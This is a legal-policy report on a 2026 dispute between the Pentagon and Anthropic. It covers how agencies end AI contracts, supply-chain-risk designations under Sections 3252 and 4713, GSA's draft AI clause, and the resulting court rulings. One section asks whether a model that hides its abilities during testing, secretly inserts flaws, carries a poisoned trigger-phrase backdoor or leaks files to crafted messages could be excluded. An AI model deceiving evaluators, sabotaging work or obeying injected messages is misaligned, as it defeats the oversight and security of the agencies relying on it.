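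But the court accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own AI vendor, and its ruling leaves agencies free to end their contracts with Anthropic lawfully. It applied a stricter test than the one in *Umbehr* because the government had gone well beyond ending contracts. Quietly ending them over the terms of use would have been much easier to defend.

### When the contract has no termination clause

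A developer can't necessarily avoid termination for convenience by leaving the clause out of its contract. *G. L. Christian & Associates v. United States* (1963) concerned a housing project at Fort Polk, Louisiana, that the Army cancelled after deciding to deactivate the post. The contract had no such clause, and the contractor claimed the profits it had expected to earn. The Court of Claims read the clause into the contract because procurement regulations with the force of law required it, so the contractor lost its claim to those profits.

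Later courts have applied the *Christian* doctrine only to mandatory clauses that express a significant and deeply ingrained procurement policy. Termination for convenience is the classic example. The doctrine probably would not erase a notice period or exit payment properly negotiated under the commercial rules, because those rules permit changes to the termination paragraph. It is a bigger risk for a developer that hopes to benefit from an agency's drafting mistake.

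### Agreements outside the usual procedure

The Pentagon buys some new technology through "other transaction" agreements, which Congress created partly to attract companies that avoid ordinary government contracting. These are not procurement contracts, and the FAR's clauses do not apply unless the parties include them. The parties negotiate any right to terminate, the notice period and the payment. If they leave out a termination clause, the *Christian* doctrine would probably not supply one, because it relies on procurement regulations that don't govern the agreement.

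If the agency bought the model through a reseller, it sends its termination notice to the reseller, which then ends its own order with the developer. If the model is only one component of a larger product, the agency can terminate part of the contract, but the rest of the product may not work without the model. Substituting another model would change the contract, which under the standard commercial terms requires both parties' written agreement.

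Many agencies buy through the Multiple Award Schedule, a government-wide catalogue of contracts that GSA negotiates in advance. An agency can end its own order without affecting other agencies' orders. GSA can cancel the underlying schedule contract, which stops agencies from placing new orders under it, but existing orders would normally have to be ended separately. GSA's standard schedule terms have let the supplier cancel on 30 days' notice, so a developer may find it easier to leave the catalogue than to abandon an order it has accepted.

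### Letting an option lapse

Many federal contracts run for a base year, followed by option years that the government can take up. An agency that wants to leave can let the next option lapse. It generally owes no termination charges, and the contractor has no right to the next year's business.

The drawback of letting a contract expire is that it can take months. If an agency finds a dangerous fault two months into a contract year, it would have to either terminate or pay for ten more months of a model it does not want to use. It can stop using the model in the meantime, since a duty to pay for a service does not usually include a duty to use it. Waiting makes more sense in a dispute over price or terms of use. An agency that declines to renew can still face a retaliation claim, because *Umbehr* also involved a refusal to let a contract renew.

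### The Pentagon's $200 million agreement

The Pentagon's July 2025 agreement with Anthropic was, according to Anthropic, a two-year prototype other transaction agreement. Its $200 million ceiling is the most the government may spend under the agreement. The amount the government has legally committed, or "obligated", can be much smaller.

HigherGov's *HQ08832590014*, a contract-database entry that reproduces the Pentagon's announcement, lists $1,999,998 obligated at the time of the award, only about 1 percent of the ceiling. The entry dates from 2025, and the Pentagon may have committed more money later. The announcement gave an estimated completion date of July 2026, but the database gives an end date of July 14, 2027, which fits Anthropic's description of a two-year agreement.

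Suppose the Pentagon had ended the agreement early. The public award record does not include the agreement's termination terms, so this example uses the formula from the FAR's commercial clause with hypothetical figures for work and costs.

1. **The Pentagon sends a notice.** Anthropic stops work and tells any subcontractors to stop.
2. **They agree how much work is complete.** Say it is 60 percent of the work covered by the first $1,999,998. Anthropic has earned about $1.2 million.
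3. **Anthropic adds its termination charges.** It shows that ending the agreement early caused $150,000 in costs that it could not reasonably have avoided. The total is now about $1.35 million.
4. **The Pentagon subtracts what it has already paid.** If it has paid $800,000, it owes about $550,000 more.
5. **The rest of the ceiling disappears.** Anthropic has no claim to the other $198 million, because the Pentagon never ordered that work.

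If the Pentagon had instead let the funded work finish and ordered nothing more, it would have paid the full $1,999,998 and no termination charges. The difference from terminating is trivial for either side. Replacing Claude was probably the greater difficulty. *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (Axios, 2026) reports that a Pentagon official conceded in February 2026 that Claude would be hard to replace quickly, because rival companies were "just behind" in specialized government uses.

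Ending the agreement would not have removed Claude from the Pentagon's networks either, because the department had been using Claude Gov through Anthropic's partners since March 2025, four months before the award. Emil Michael's memorandum justifying the supply-chain-risk designation refers to Anthropic's "existing contract with our Prime contractor". The Pentagon would have had to deal with those partners separately.

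### What agencies actually ended

The Pentagon does not seem to have terminated the July 2025 agreement in the first weeks of the dispute. On February 27, 2026, Hegseth announced that Anthropic would continue to provide its services for up to six months, which is hard to reconcile with an immediate termination. The department later ordered its components to remove Anthropic's products, but that order was not a notice terminating the contract.

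On the same day, the president directed other agencies to stop using Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded that they responded in different ways. GSA took the clearest contractual action. It removed Anthropic from the Multiple Award Schedule, according to Venable's *Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns*. Anthropic's complaint, reproduced in *Anthropic sues over supply chain risk designation*, says GSA also terminated its "OneGov" agreement with the company. Under a deal announced in August 2025, GSA had arranged to offer Claude to all three branches of government.

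| Agency | What it did | Effect on contracts |
|---|---|---|
| GSA | Took Anthropic off its schedule and ended the OneGov agreement | Ended at least one agreement |
| State Department | Told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic and remove it as a subcontractor | Ordered cancellations |
| National Nuclear Security Administration | Issued stop-work orders to Anthropic | Paused work |
| Treasury Department | Announced that it was ending all use, and removed the models within a week | No termination notice made public |
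| Office of Personnel Management | Blocked access to Claude | No termination notice made public |
| Department of Veterans Affairs | Suspended access until further guidance | No termination notice made public |

Several agencies argued in court that they had merely done "internal IT housekeeping" by choosing among optional models. The judge rejected this argument for eight civilian agencies, including GSA, State and Treasury, because they had issued final orders to carry out an unlawful presidential directive. She ruled the other way for Veterans Affairs and four other agencies because their steps did not clearly amount to a final decision. The reasoning against the eight would not cover an agency that dropped Claude for its own reasons, such as cost or poor performance.

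By the time of the final ruling in August, the government was arguing that it had not yet terminated Anthropic's federal contracts. A preliminary injunction on March 26 had restored the situation from before the directives, which probably explains how this could be true despite GSA's termination. Because a court reversed the cutoff within a month, the episode is poor evidence of how easily agencies could do without Claude.

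### What termination leaves in place

Ending one agency's contract has no legal effect on another agency's. If the Treasury ends its Claude subscription, the Energy Department can keep its own. A contractor that sells to the Treasury can also keep using Claude to write its own software or serve private customers, unless its contract with the Treasury forbids this. The public can still buy access to Claude.

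Even the Pentagon's formal designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, a much stronger measure than ending a contract, did not cover all use of the company's products. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) notes that the clauses behind the designation leave contractors free to use those products outside their defense work. Anthropic's chief executive took the same view in *A statement from Dario Amodei*, telling customers that the designation covered only their use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts.

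An agency may also get a model for free, and terminating an older contract would not end that access. In April 2026 Anthropic began giving government partners access to its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity, and it committed substantial resources to the work at no cost to national-security customers. According to news reports cited in the court's ruling, the National Security Agency and NASA had started deploying the model.

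When a copy of a model is on a government network, ending the contract may end the agency's license, but it doesn't delete the weights or stop the software from running. The agency or its hosting company has to do that. Officials who worry that a model is unsafe therefore need to order its removal as well as end the contract, and should probably order the removal first.

### The "any lawful use" memorandum

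Agencies can leave a contract easily, but the Pentagon has also tried to make it harder for developers to limit how their models are used while a contract lasts. Hegseth set out the "any lawful use" requirement in a memorandum of January 9, 2026, and gave acquisition officials 180 days to carry it out.

The department had already made the same demand of Anthropic in the fall of 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil. It asked the company to drop all its usage restrictions and let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use the model for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept the two at the center of the later dispute.

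The memorandum could govern what contracting officers put in new contracts but could not change existing ones, because the standard commercial terms require both parties to agree in writing to any change. The department's leverage over an existing supplier is that it can terminate the contract, let an option lapse or buy elsewhere.

The FAR offers some support for a developer that resists the clause. Agencies must generally buy commercial software under the licenses that companies customarily offer the public, and should not require extra usage rights unless both sides agree. But this rule applies only where the customary license meets the government's needs, and the Pentagon can argue that a license forbidding some lawful military operations doesn't meet them. The rule also doesn't apply to other transaction agreements. A company that dislikes the clause can refuse to sign, so the outcome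 depends on how much each side needs the deal.

Hegseth's main argument is that the military and elected officials, not a software vendor, should decide how the country fights. This is a serious point, because a commander who needs a company's permission for a lawful operation has given that company a kind of veto. Trade associations for government contractors could accept this point and still object to how the Pentagon responded. In the Industry Trade Associations' *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), they argued that the department had used a national-security finding as a pretext in a disagreement over commercial terms and had bypassed its established processes.

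Anthropic objected to the clause, arguing that "lawful" and "safe" are different standards. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. The company also doubted Claude's reliability in lethal autonomous warfare. This seems a stronger safety argument, because a legal operation can still go wrong if the model malfunctions. A developer that accepts "any lawful use" has no contractual right to forbid such an operation, though it can warn the agency, and the agency can still decide not to go ahead.

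### GSA's proposed AI clause

On March 6, 2026, GSA published a draft clause that would have applied much the same rule to AI purchases made through its schedule. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have required the contractor to grant the government an irrevocable license to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. The developer could not have withdrawn that license, but the draft left the government's right to terminate the contract in place.

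The draft also said that a system must not refuse requests because of its developer's "discretionary policies", but that this did not require retraining the model or changing its weights. If a filter causes the refusals, the developer can comply by switching it off. The two provisions are much harder to reconcile when a refusal is trained into the model, because it might break the first even though the second excuses the developer from retraining the model to remove it.

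Other parts of the draft would have let an agency act on safety concerns without first ending the contract. The government could have run its own tests on the deployed system and suspended use until the contractor fixed any performance problems. Contractors would have had seven days to report a change that materially weakened a model's safety guardrails.

Contractors objected to both the substance and the procedure. Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) pointed out that the clause would override commercial license terms the government had already accepted. Sheppard Mullin's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) noted that GSA had released it through a routine schedule update instead of the usual rulemaking process, with very little time for comment. *GSA's Proposed AI Clause* (Letson, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026) reported that GSA later accepted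 comments until April 3.

GSA then published a revised clause on June 17, 2026, that dropped the "any lawful" license. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the government could use a model only for the purposes and scope of work in the particular contract or order, and only with its commercially available features. The revised clause covers large language models that process government data, except those built into common products such as word processors. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) describes it as still imposing substantial obligations on contractors.

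The revision also makes it harder for an agency to end a contract for cause when a model violates the government's "unbiased AI" principles, which require truthful and politically neutral answers. The March draft made the contractor pay reasonable decommissioning costs in that case. The June version requires the agency to first give specific written notice and a chance to fix the problem, and it caps the contractor's liability. These protections apply to termination for cause, so an agency that did not want to wait could presumably still terminate for convenience and pay for the removal itself.

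The clause was still a proposal when the comment period closed on August 3, 2026. If GSA adopts the June version, a civilian agency buying through the schedule would get narrower rights to a model than Hegseth's memorandum requires for the Pentagon. A developer could then sell the same model to civilian agencies and the Pentagon under different limits, or refuse the Pentagon's terms and keep selling to civilian agencies.

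## What is a supply-chain-risk designation, and what does it forbid?

An agency that designates a supplier a supply-chain risk can exclude the company from a whole class of purchases and tell other contractors not to use it as a subcontractor. Officials must first put certain findings in writing, and a court can later examine them. By contrast, an agency can terminate a contract for convenience without finding anything wrong with the supplier.

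Congress has granted this power in two laws. Section 3252 dates from 2010, when Congress worried that the globalization of the information technology industry had left the Pentagon's systems open to attack. Section 4713, which covers a much wider range of technology, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, Title II of the *SECURE Technology Act*. The secretary of defense can use either section, and Hegseth used both against Anthropic in March 2026.

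### How the statutes define the risk

Section 3252, titled *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk* in the U.S. Code, addresses the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage a national-security system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function", or "otherwise subvert" it at any stage from design to maintenance. The statute doesn't define "adversary". The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the threat as "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

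The adversary's act must also be connected to a harm, such as surveillance of the system or disruption of its work. The connecting words are "so as to", which could mean either "in order to" or "with the result that". The difference matters mainly for a developer whose product fails by accident, because only the first reading requires an intent to cause harm.

The definition in Section 4713, listed in the U.S. Code as *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks*, is broader. It covers acts by "any person", adds extracting data to the list of acts, and replaces "subvert" with the more neutral "manipulate". It covers the information on a system as well as the system itself.

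Both definitions concern a risk, so an agency that has grounds to expect tampering can exclude a supplier before any occurs, even if the supplier has a clean record.

### Who decides, and by what steps

The two sections also differ in their procedures.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The secretary of defense, the Army, the Navy or the Air Force | The head of an executive agency |
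| What it covers | National-security systems and items bought for them | Most information and telecommunications technology, including cloud services |
| Advice needed | Consultation with procurement or other relevant officials | A joint recommendation from the agency's chief acquisition officer and chief information officer |
| Written findings | The exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same findings, plus the scope of the exclusion |
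| Supplier's right to reply | None in the statute | Notice, then 30 days to respond |
| Urgent exception | None | The agency head may decide first and hear the supplier afterwards |
| Notice to Congress | Required, with a discussion of the alternatives considered | Required, with the same discussion |
| Court review | No special route, so a supplier can sue in a federal district court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days |
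| Expiry | None | December 31, 2033 |

National-security systems include those used for intelligence, for commanding forces, or as an integral part of a weapon. Section 3252 probably wouldn't cover an AI model that drafts routine memos on an unclassified network, but Section 4713 almost certainly would, because it covers cloud computing "of all types" and even services that include incidental information technology.

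Under Section 4713, two senior agency officers must first conclude that a purchase carries a "significant" supply-chain risk. The agency then notifies the supplier, sharing as much of its reasoning as security allows, and keeps the matter confidential until it decides. After considering any reply, the agency head consults the chief information security officer and makes the written findings. The agency head must review each exclusion every year.

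Until December 2024, section 3252 had a similar internal check. It required a joint recommendation from the Pentagon's acquisition chief and chief information officer, based on a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Congress replaced this with a duty to consult, but the Pentagon's own regulations kept the older steps. In Anthropic's case, the risk assessment came from Emil Michael, who was negotiating the company's contract at the time. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that this violated the regulations. The Pentagon could presumably avoid the problem in future by amending its regulations.

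The requirement to consider less intrusive measures is potentially the strictest limit on either power. For an AI model, an agency might consider testing each new version more thoroughly, keeping the model away from sensitive tasks, or ending its contract in the ordinary way. The California court found only "boilerplate" statements that no such measures were available, and ruled them insufficient. The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, was more lenient in reviewing the Section 4713 exclusion. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), it accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude. If other courts follow that approach, the requirement will rarely stop a determined agency.

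In urgent cases, Section 4713 lets an agency head act before notifying the supplier or Congress. The agency must carry out the exclusion within 60 days of the decision and inform Congress within seven days of doing so. It must also give the supplier a hearing as soon as practicable and change the decision if the supplier's reply warrants it. The exception does not expressly let an agency postpone the joint recommendation, so the two officers apparently still have to agree first.

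Anthropic had to bring two cases because challenges to actions under Section 4713 and Section 3252 go to different courts. A supplier can challenge a Section 4713 exclusion only in the D.C. Circuit, as that court explained in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). In its May 2026 brief in that case, Anthropic treated Section 3252 as a different authority, which it was already challenging in California.

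Section 3252 also allows the Pentagon to withhold its reasons if disclosing them would pose a greater risk to national security than withholding them. A supplier then cannot obtain review "in a bid protest" (a formal challenge to how an agency awards a contract) before Congress's audit office "or in any Federal court". It isn't clear whether this blocks every lawsuit or only bid protests. In Anthropic's case, the Pentagon filed its entire record publicly.

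### What a designation bars

A designation works through purchasing decisions. The agency can refuse to buy from a supplier that fails its supply-chain standards or scores badly on supply-chain risk in a bid comparison. It can also refuse to let a contractor hire that supplier for work on the agency's contract. Section 4713 adds the power to find that a company is not a "responsible source", a status usually legally required to win federal contracts.

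The power over subcontractors most clearly distinguishes a designation from termination. If an integrator's product includes a developer's model, the agency can order the integrator to leave that developer out. The agency can do this only if the purchase already has some formal link to supply-chain risk, such as a clause in the contract or a factor in the competition.

A contractor can keep doing unrelated business with the supplier. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* lists the Justice Department's statements about these limits in Anthropic's California case. The department said contractors could still use Claude in work for commercial customers and other federal agencies. They could also use Claude under a general license to write software for a Pentagon national-security system, as long as Anthropic was not a formal subcontractor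 on the project.

That last concession fits the Pentagon's regulations, which cover technology that a contract requires a contractor to use but not equipment that the contractor acquires incidentally. The Pentagon could still forbid contractors to write its software with Claude, but it would need some authority other than the Section 3252 designation.

The Justice Department made these statements about Section 3252. Section 4713 covers more kinds of technology, but the actions it authorizes also concern purchases and subcontracts. Neither section supports Hegseth's February 27, 2026, announcement that no military contractor could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The government later conceded that the order had no statutory basis.

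A designation by one agency doesn't bind another. Sections 3252 and 4713 list the actions an agency may take, and removing a product it already has isn't among them. An agency can usually remove software from its own computers without special permission from Congress because it owns them.

### Exclusion orders that reach several agencies

The 2018 law also created a way to act against a supplier across agencies, through the Federal Acquisition Security Council, a body of officials from several agencies. Under the U.S. Code's *Functions and authorities*, the council recommends supply-chain-risk standards for the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop. It also identifies or develops criteria for sharing information about such risks. Its strongest power is to recommend that agencies stop buying from a source or remove its products from their systems. The council set out the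 procedure in a final rule that took effect in September 2021 (Federal Acquisition Security Council, 2021).

The secretaries of defense and homeland security and the director of national intelligence can issue binding exclusion orders, but the council cannot, according to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025). Each official covers a different part of the government, so an exclusion applies government-wide only if all three issue matching orders.

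The first public order covered far less than the whole government. The director of national intelligence issued it in September 2025 against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company. It excluded Acronis from all purchases by the intelligence community. It also required the removal of Acronis products from intelligence systems and from systems that hold "sensitive compartmented information", a category of tightly controlled intelligence, according to *First FASC Order Could Broadly Impact ICT Supply Chains and National Security* (2025).

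The official entry, reproduced in Crowell & Moring's *Off the (Supply) Chain* (2025), extends the order to Acronis's subsidiaries and affiliates. Contractors signing new or modified contracts could no longer supply Acronis products to agencies covered by the order. The same ban would apply to any other agency that adopted the order, according to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025).

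The National Law Review notes that officials gave no reason in the order. The order therefore doesn't show whether they feared foreign control, had found a technical flaw, or had intelligence about a specific plot. That makes it a poor guide to how the government would treat an American developer with an unsafe model.

### Kaspersky, Huawei and other foreign suppliers

The government's best-known exclusions of foreign technology relied on other laws. In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security used its cybersecurity powers to order civilian agencies to find and remove software made by Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. Congress then banned Kaspersky products throughout the federal government in that year's defense authorization act. In 2024 the Commerce Department used separate rules on foreign technology to bar Kaspersky from selling its software to anyone in the United States.

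Congress has also restricted purchases from specific Chinese companies by statute. Section 889 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019 stops federal agencies from buying equipment from the telecommunications companies Huawei and ZTE, and it restricts equipment from Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua. Starting in December 2027, a 2022 law will restrict federal purchases of products containing chips from three Chinese manufacturers, including SMIC.

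Section 889 restricts more of a contractor's own business than a designation does. It generally bars agencies from contracting with a company that uses the listed equipment as an essential part of its systems, even if that use is unrelated to federal work. Hegseth's February announcement would have had a comparable effect on companies that used Claude, but Congress had not passed a statute about Anthropic like the one naming Huawei and ZTE.

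These cases mostly concerned suppliers that a foreign government might influence or control. But Section 4713 forbids an agency to exclude an otherwise qualified supplier "based solely on the fact of foreign ownership". The agency still has to explain how someone might tamper with the product or extract information from it.

### Could an unreliable or deceptive model qualify?

An AI model might be dangerous even if its developer is honest and wants it to work. It might misidentify targets, invent intelligence reports, or conceal its abilities during testing. Whether an agency could treat such a model as a supply-chain risk depends on how one reads the definition.

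On the narrow reading, a supply-chain risk exists only if someone intends harm or acts by deception. "Sabotage" and "maliciously introduce" describe hostile conduct, so "subvert" and "manipulate" should also be limited to hostile conduct. The California court read Section 3252 this way in 2026, and Judge Karen Henderson read Section 4713 this way in her dissent from the D.C. Circuit's decision. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, quotes Henderson's phrase "intentionally subversive acts".

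Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the court's broader reading does not fit Congress's statements about the threats it had in mind. If the narrow reading is right, an honest developer's mistakes, however serious, are not a supply-chain risk.

The broad reading, which the D.C. Circuit's majority adopted for Section 4713, does not require a bad motive. The majority took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. A developer that trains a model to refuse certain military tasks fits those definitions fairly easily, because it deliberately shapes the model and so prevents the agency from using some of the model's functions.

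Even on the broad reading, an unreliable model is harder to fit within the definition, which still requires a person who manipulates something. Suppose a developer trains a model to analyze satellite images accurately, but it sometimes mistakes a bus for a missile launcher. Although the developer arranged the training, it did not deliberately cause that error.

The government could argue that "so as to" means only "with the result that", and that the developer's design does disrupt the agency's work. On that reading, almost any serious software bug would qualify. Courts may defer to the Pentagon about how large a risk is, but they would probably hesitate to treat a mistake in a product as manipulation of it.

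Michael's memorandum on Anthropic made a similar argument, warning that Claude might "drift", or become worse as Anthropic introduced new data. The evidence undercut this, since a deployed Claude model does not change and the Pentagon can test any replacement before using it.

A deceptive model looks more like the saboteur Congress had in mind. A contractor's employee who secretly put flaws in military software would be committing sabotage on either reading. But if a misaligned model does the same thing without anyone wanting it to, there may be no "person" responsible, because federal law's general definition of that word includes individuals and companies, and nothing in it suggests that it includes software. The government would have to attribute the model's behavior to the developer, which may have tried hard to prevent it.

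The case changes if someone may have tampered with the model. An outsider could plant harmful examples in the training data so that the model misbehaves when a certain phrase appears in its input. That would be a malicious act by a person, even though the developer is innocent. Officials might not be able to tell whether the deception came from tampering or from ordinary training, but they would need to show only a risk of tampering. They would still need some evidence beyond a general worry about hidden backdoors, which applies to every model whose inner workings nobody fully understands.

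The designation best fits a model that outsiders can exploit. If a foreign spy could write a message that makes a model reveal classified files, there is a risk that "any person may" extract data through it. The developer's good intentions would not matter on either reading, because the spy has the hostile intent. A foreign intelligence service could also count as an "adversary" under Section 3252. A 2010 Senate report on that section supports this interpretation because it mentions systems that attackers could exploit through malicious code "and other defects introduced by suppliers".

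Even then, the agency would have to explain why it could not use a less intrusive measure, such as disconnecting the model from sensitive files, screening incoming messages, or waiting for a repaired version. It would be hard to justify excluding everything a developer sells because of a security flaw in one model, unless the developer could not or would not fix the flaw.

An agency could also include safety tests in the standards suppliers must meet and exclude suppliers that fail, but the statutes allow this only for standards meant to reduce supply-chain risk. A test of whether outsiders can hijack a model would probably qualify, but a test of how often the model makes ordinary errors might not.

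An agency that buys an unreliable model directly has little reason to argue over these words, because it can end the contract. It would have more reason if the model were part of an integrator's product and the integrator refused to replace it. Even then, the agency could threaten to end the integrator's contract, which might well get the model replaced without a designation.

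## Why did the Pentagon label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and what have the courts decided?

Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could choose a target and fire on it without a human decision. The Pentagon responded in March 2026 by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk twice, once under Section 3252 and once under Section 4713. A federal judge in California ruled the Section 3252 designation unlawful in August. A divided appeals court in Washington upheld the Section 4713 designation in September, so the Pentagon can still keep Claude out of its systems.

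### From negotiation to ultimatum

Both restrictions were in force when the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the department documented no supply-chain concern about Anthropic until it decided to designate the company a supply-chain risk.

From December 2025 to early March 2026, Emil Michael and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language. Amodei warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. In a January 15 email, he said Anthropic's proposed limits came from knowing how its models fail, not from doubts about how the Pentagon runs its operations. He offered several times to help the department switch suppliers.

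The argument soon became public. In January Amodei published an essay calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons in democracies, and in February he discussed the subject with the New York Times. Hegseth said the department would not use AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

The two men met on February 24. According to Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But he said that other vendors had never raised such concerns and that no vendor would have a veto over the department. He did not say Claude was unsafe or open to tampering. The government has not disputed Heck's account.

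Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. He mentioned the Defense Production Act as an alternative. Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. He added that military decisions belong to the Pentagon and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

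### The announcements and the formal findings

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that period. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. Both men attacked the company's politics as well as its contract terms. Trump called the company "radical left" and "woke", and Hegseth accused it of "corporate virtue-signaling".

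The formal paperwork followed within days of February 27. Michael's four-page memorandum explaining the risk is dated March 2, the following Monday. Hegseth made two determinations on March 3, one under each statute. Anthropic received notice on March 4 and had 30 days to ask the department to reconsider the Section 3252 designation. It saw the documents behind that designation only after it sued.

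On the same Wednesday, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote that "we are very close here". In his memorandum two days earlier, he had described Anthropic as an unacceptable threat to national security. The talks failed, and on March 9 Anthropic filed two lawsuits. One, in California, challenged the Section 3252 designation and the February 27 announcements, and the other, in the D.C. Circuit, challenged the exclusion under Section 4713.

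### The government's case

The government's best argument is that Anthropic deliberately trains limits into Claude, and a military user may not know about a limit until the model refuses an order. This argument does not depend on Anthropic intending harm. In its September opinion, the D.C. Circuit noted that Anthropic had prevented Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. The company also trains Claude on a "constitution" of general principles, including respect for privacy and political freedom. It is hard to predict how a model will apply such broad principles to an unusual military task.

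The court wrote that Claude's restrictions had already stopped the model more than once from doing what government users asked. The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025 are the best-documented example.

Anthropic and the Pentagon had also disagreed over whether Anthropic's contractual restrictions covered an ongoing military operation overseas. According to Michael, an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation while talking to a company that supplied the Pentagon with software. Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at a December 4 meeting that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to a restriction. That would be a bad arrangement during combat, even if Anthropic always answered and granted the exception.

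The government's lawyers also argued that testing may not reveal everything a developer has trained into a new version of an AI model, so the Pentagon has to trust the developer. They said Anthropic might secretly change a future model to reflect its principles if it cared enough about them, whatever the contract allowed. Ending Anthropic's contract would not have removed this risk, since Claude also reached the Pentagon inside other contractors' products.

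The America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. The institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* summarizes its argument that a vendor that can withhold, alter or put conditions on critical technology creates an operational risk even if it does not intend sabotage.

All this gives the Pentagon good reasons to prefer another supplier, and Anthropic never disputed that it could choose one. It is less clear that those reasons justify using a power that Congress created mainly to guard against hostile outsiders.

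### Anthropic's case

Anthropic argued that nothing it had done suggested sabotage, because saboteurs act in secret and it had told the Pentagon exactly which uses it would not allow. It had also offered to help replace its product.

Anthropic also answered the government's examples. The refusals the CDC encountered came from the commercial model, not Claude Gov. The executive who asked about the military operation had not tried to stop anything, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to that use. This makes the incident look minor, but it doesn't entirely answer the Pentagon's worry, because a commander still wouldn't know whether Anthropic would object to the next operation.

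Second, Anthropic argued that the government had punished it for speaking publicly. Third, it argued that it had received no warning of the government's reasons and no chance to answer them. If officials had asked, Anthropic could have explained that it had no way to reach a deployed copy of Claude. The government later stopped contesting this point in California.

Anthropic said more than 100 business customers had contacted it with concerns about the government's actions. If those actions stood, it expected to lose between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and it expected its total 2026 revenue to fall by several billion dollars.

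### The California rulings

The courts have issued four main decisions.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| March 26 | Federal district court, California | Temporarily blocked the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and the Section 3252 designation |
| April 8 | D.C. Circuit | Refused to suspend the Section 4713 exclusion while the case continued |
| August 27 | Federal district court, California | Ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims |
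| September 25 | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the Section 4713 exclusion by 2–1 |

Judge Rita Lin's March ruling was a preliminary injunction, a temporary order for a party that is likely to win and would suffer lasting harm without it. She wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. She thought the measures were meant to punish the company. She also rejected the "Orwellian notion" that the statute let officials brand an American company a potential adversary in this way, as SiliconANGLE's *Appeals court rejects Anthropic’s bid to block Pentagon blacklisting* (2026) reports. Michael called the decision "a disgrace" and said it contained dozens of factual errors.

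CBS News' *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"* quotes Lin as saying that the Pentagon could still move to other AI providers if it followed the law. Her injunction did not require anyone to buy Claude, and she delayed it for a week so that the government could respond.

In August, Lin granted summary judgment, a final ruling without a trial when the important facts are not in dispute. The central claim was under the First Amendment. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same thing regardless of the speech.

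Lin found direct evidence of the motive in Michael's memorandum. Michael had written that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on its terms and rose again when the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press. She also thought the timing pointed to that motive, because the announcements came the day after Amodei's public statement.

The timing seems to be weaker evidence than the memorandum. Amodei's statement both criticized the Pentagon's position and refused its terms, so the government could have been reacting to either. Hegseth had also threatened the designation two days earlier if Anthropic did not accept the clause. The memorandum is harder for the government to explain, because a company's press comments are weak evidence of whether it will tamper with software.

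The government argued that it would have found the same risk if Anthropic had refused in private. Lin disagreed. The Pentagon had accepted the restrictions for two years without raising a supply-chain concern, and the government had said in a court filing that it feared secret changes to Claude "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided punishment by signing the contract.

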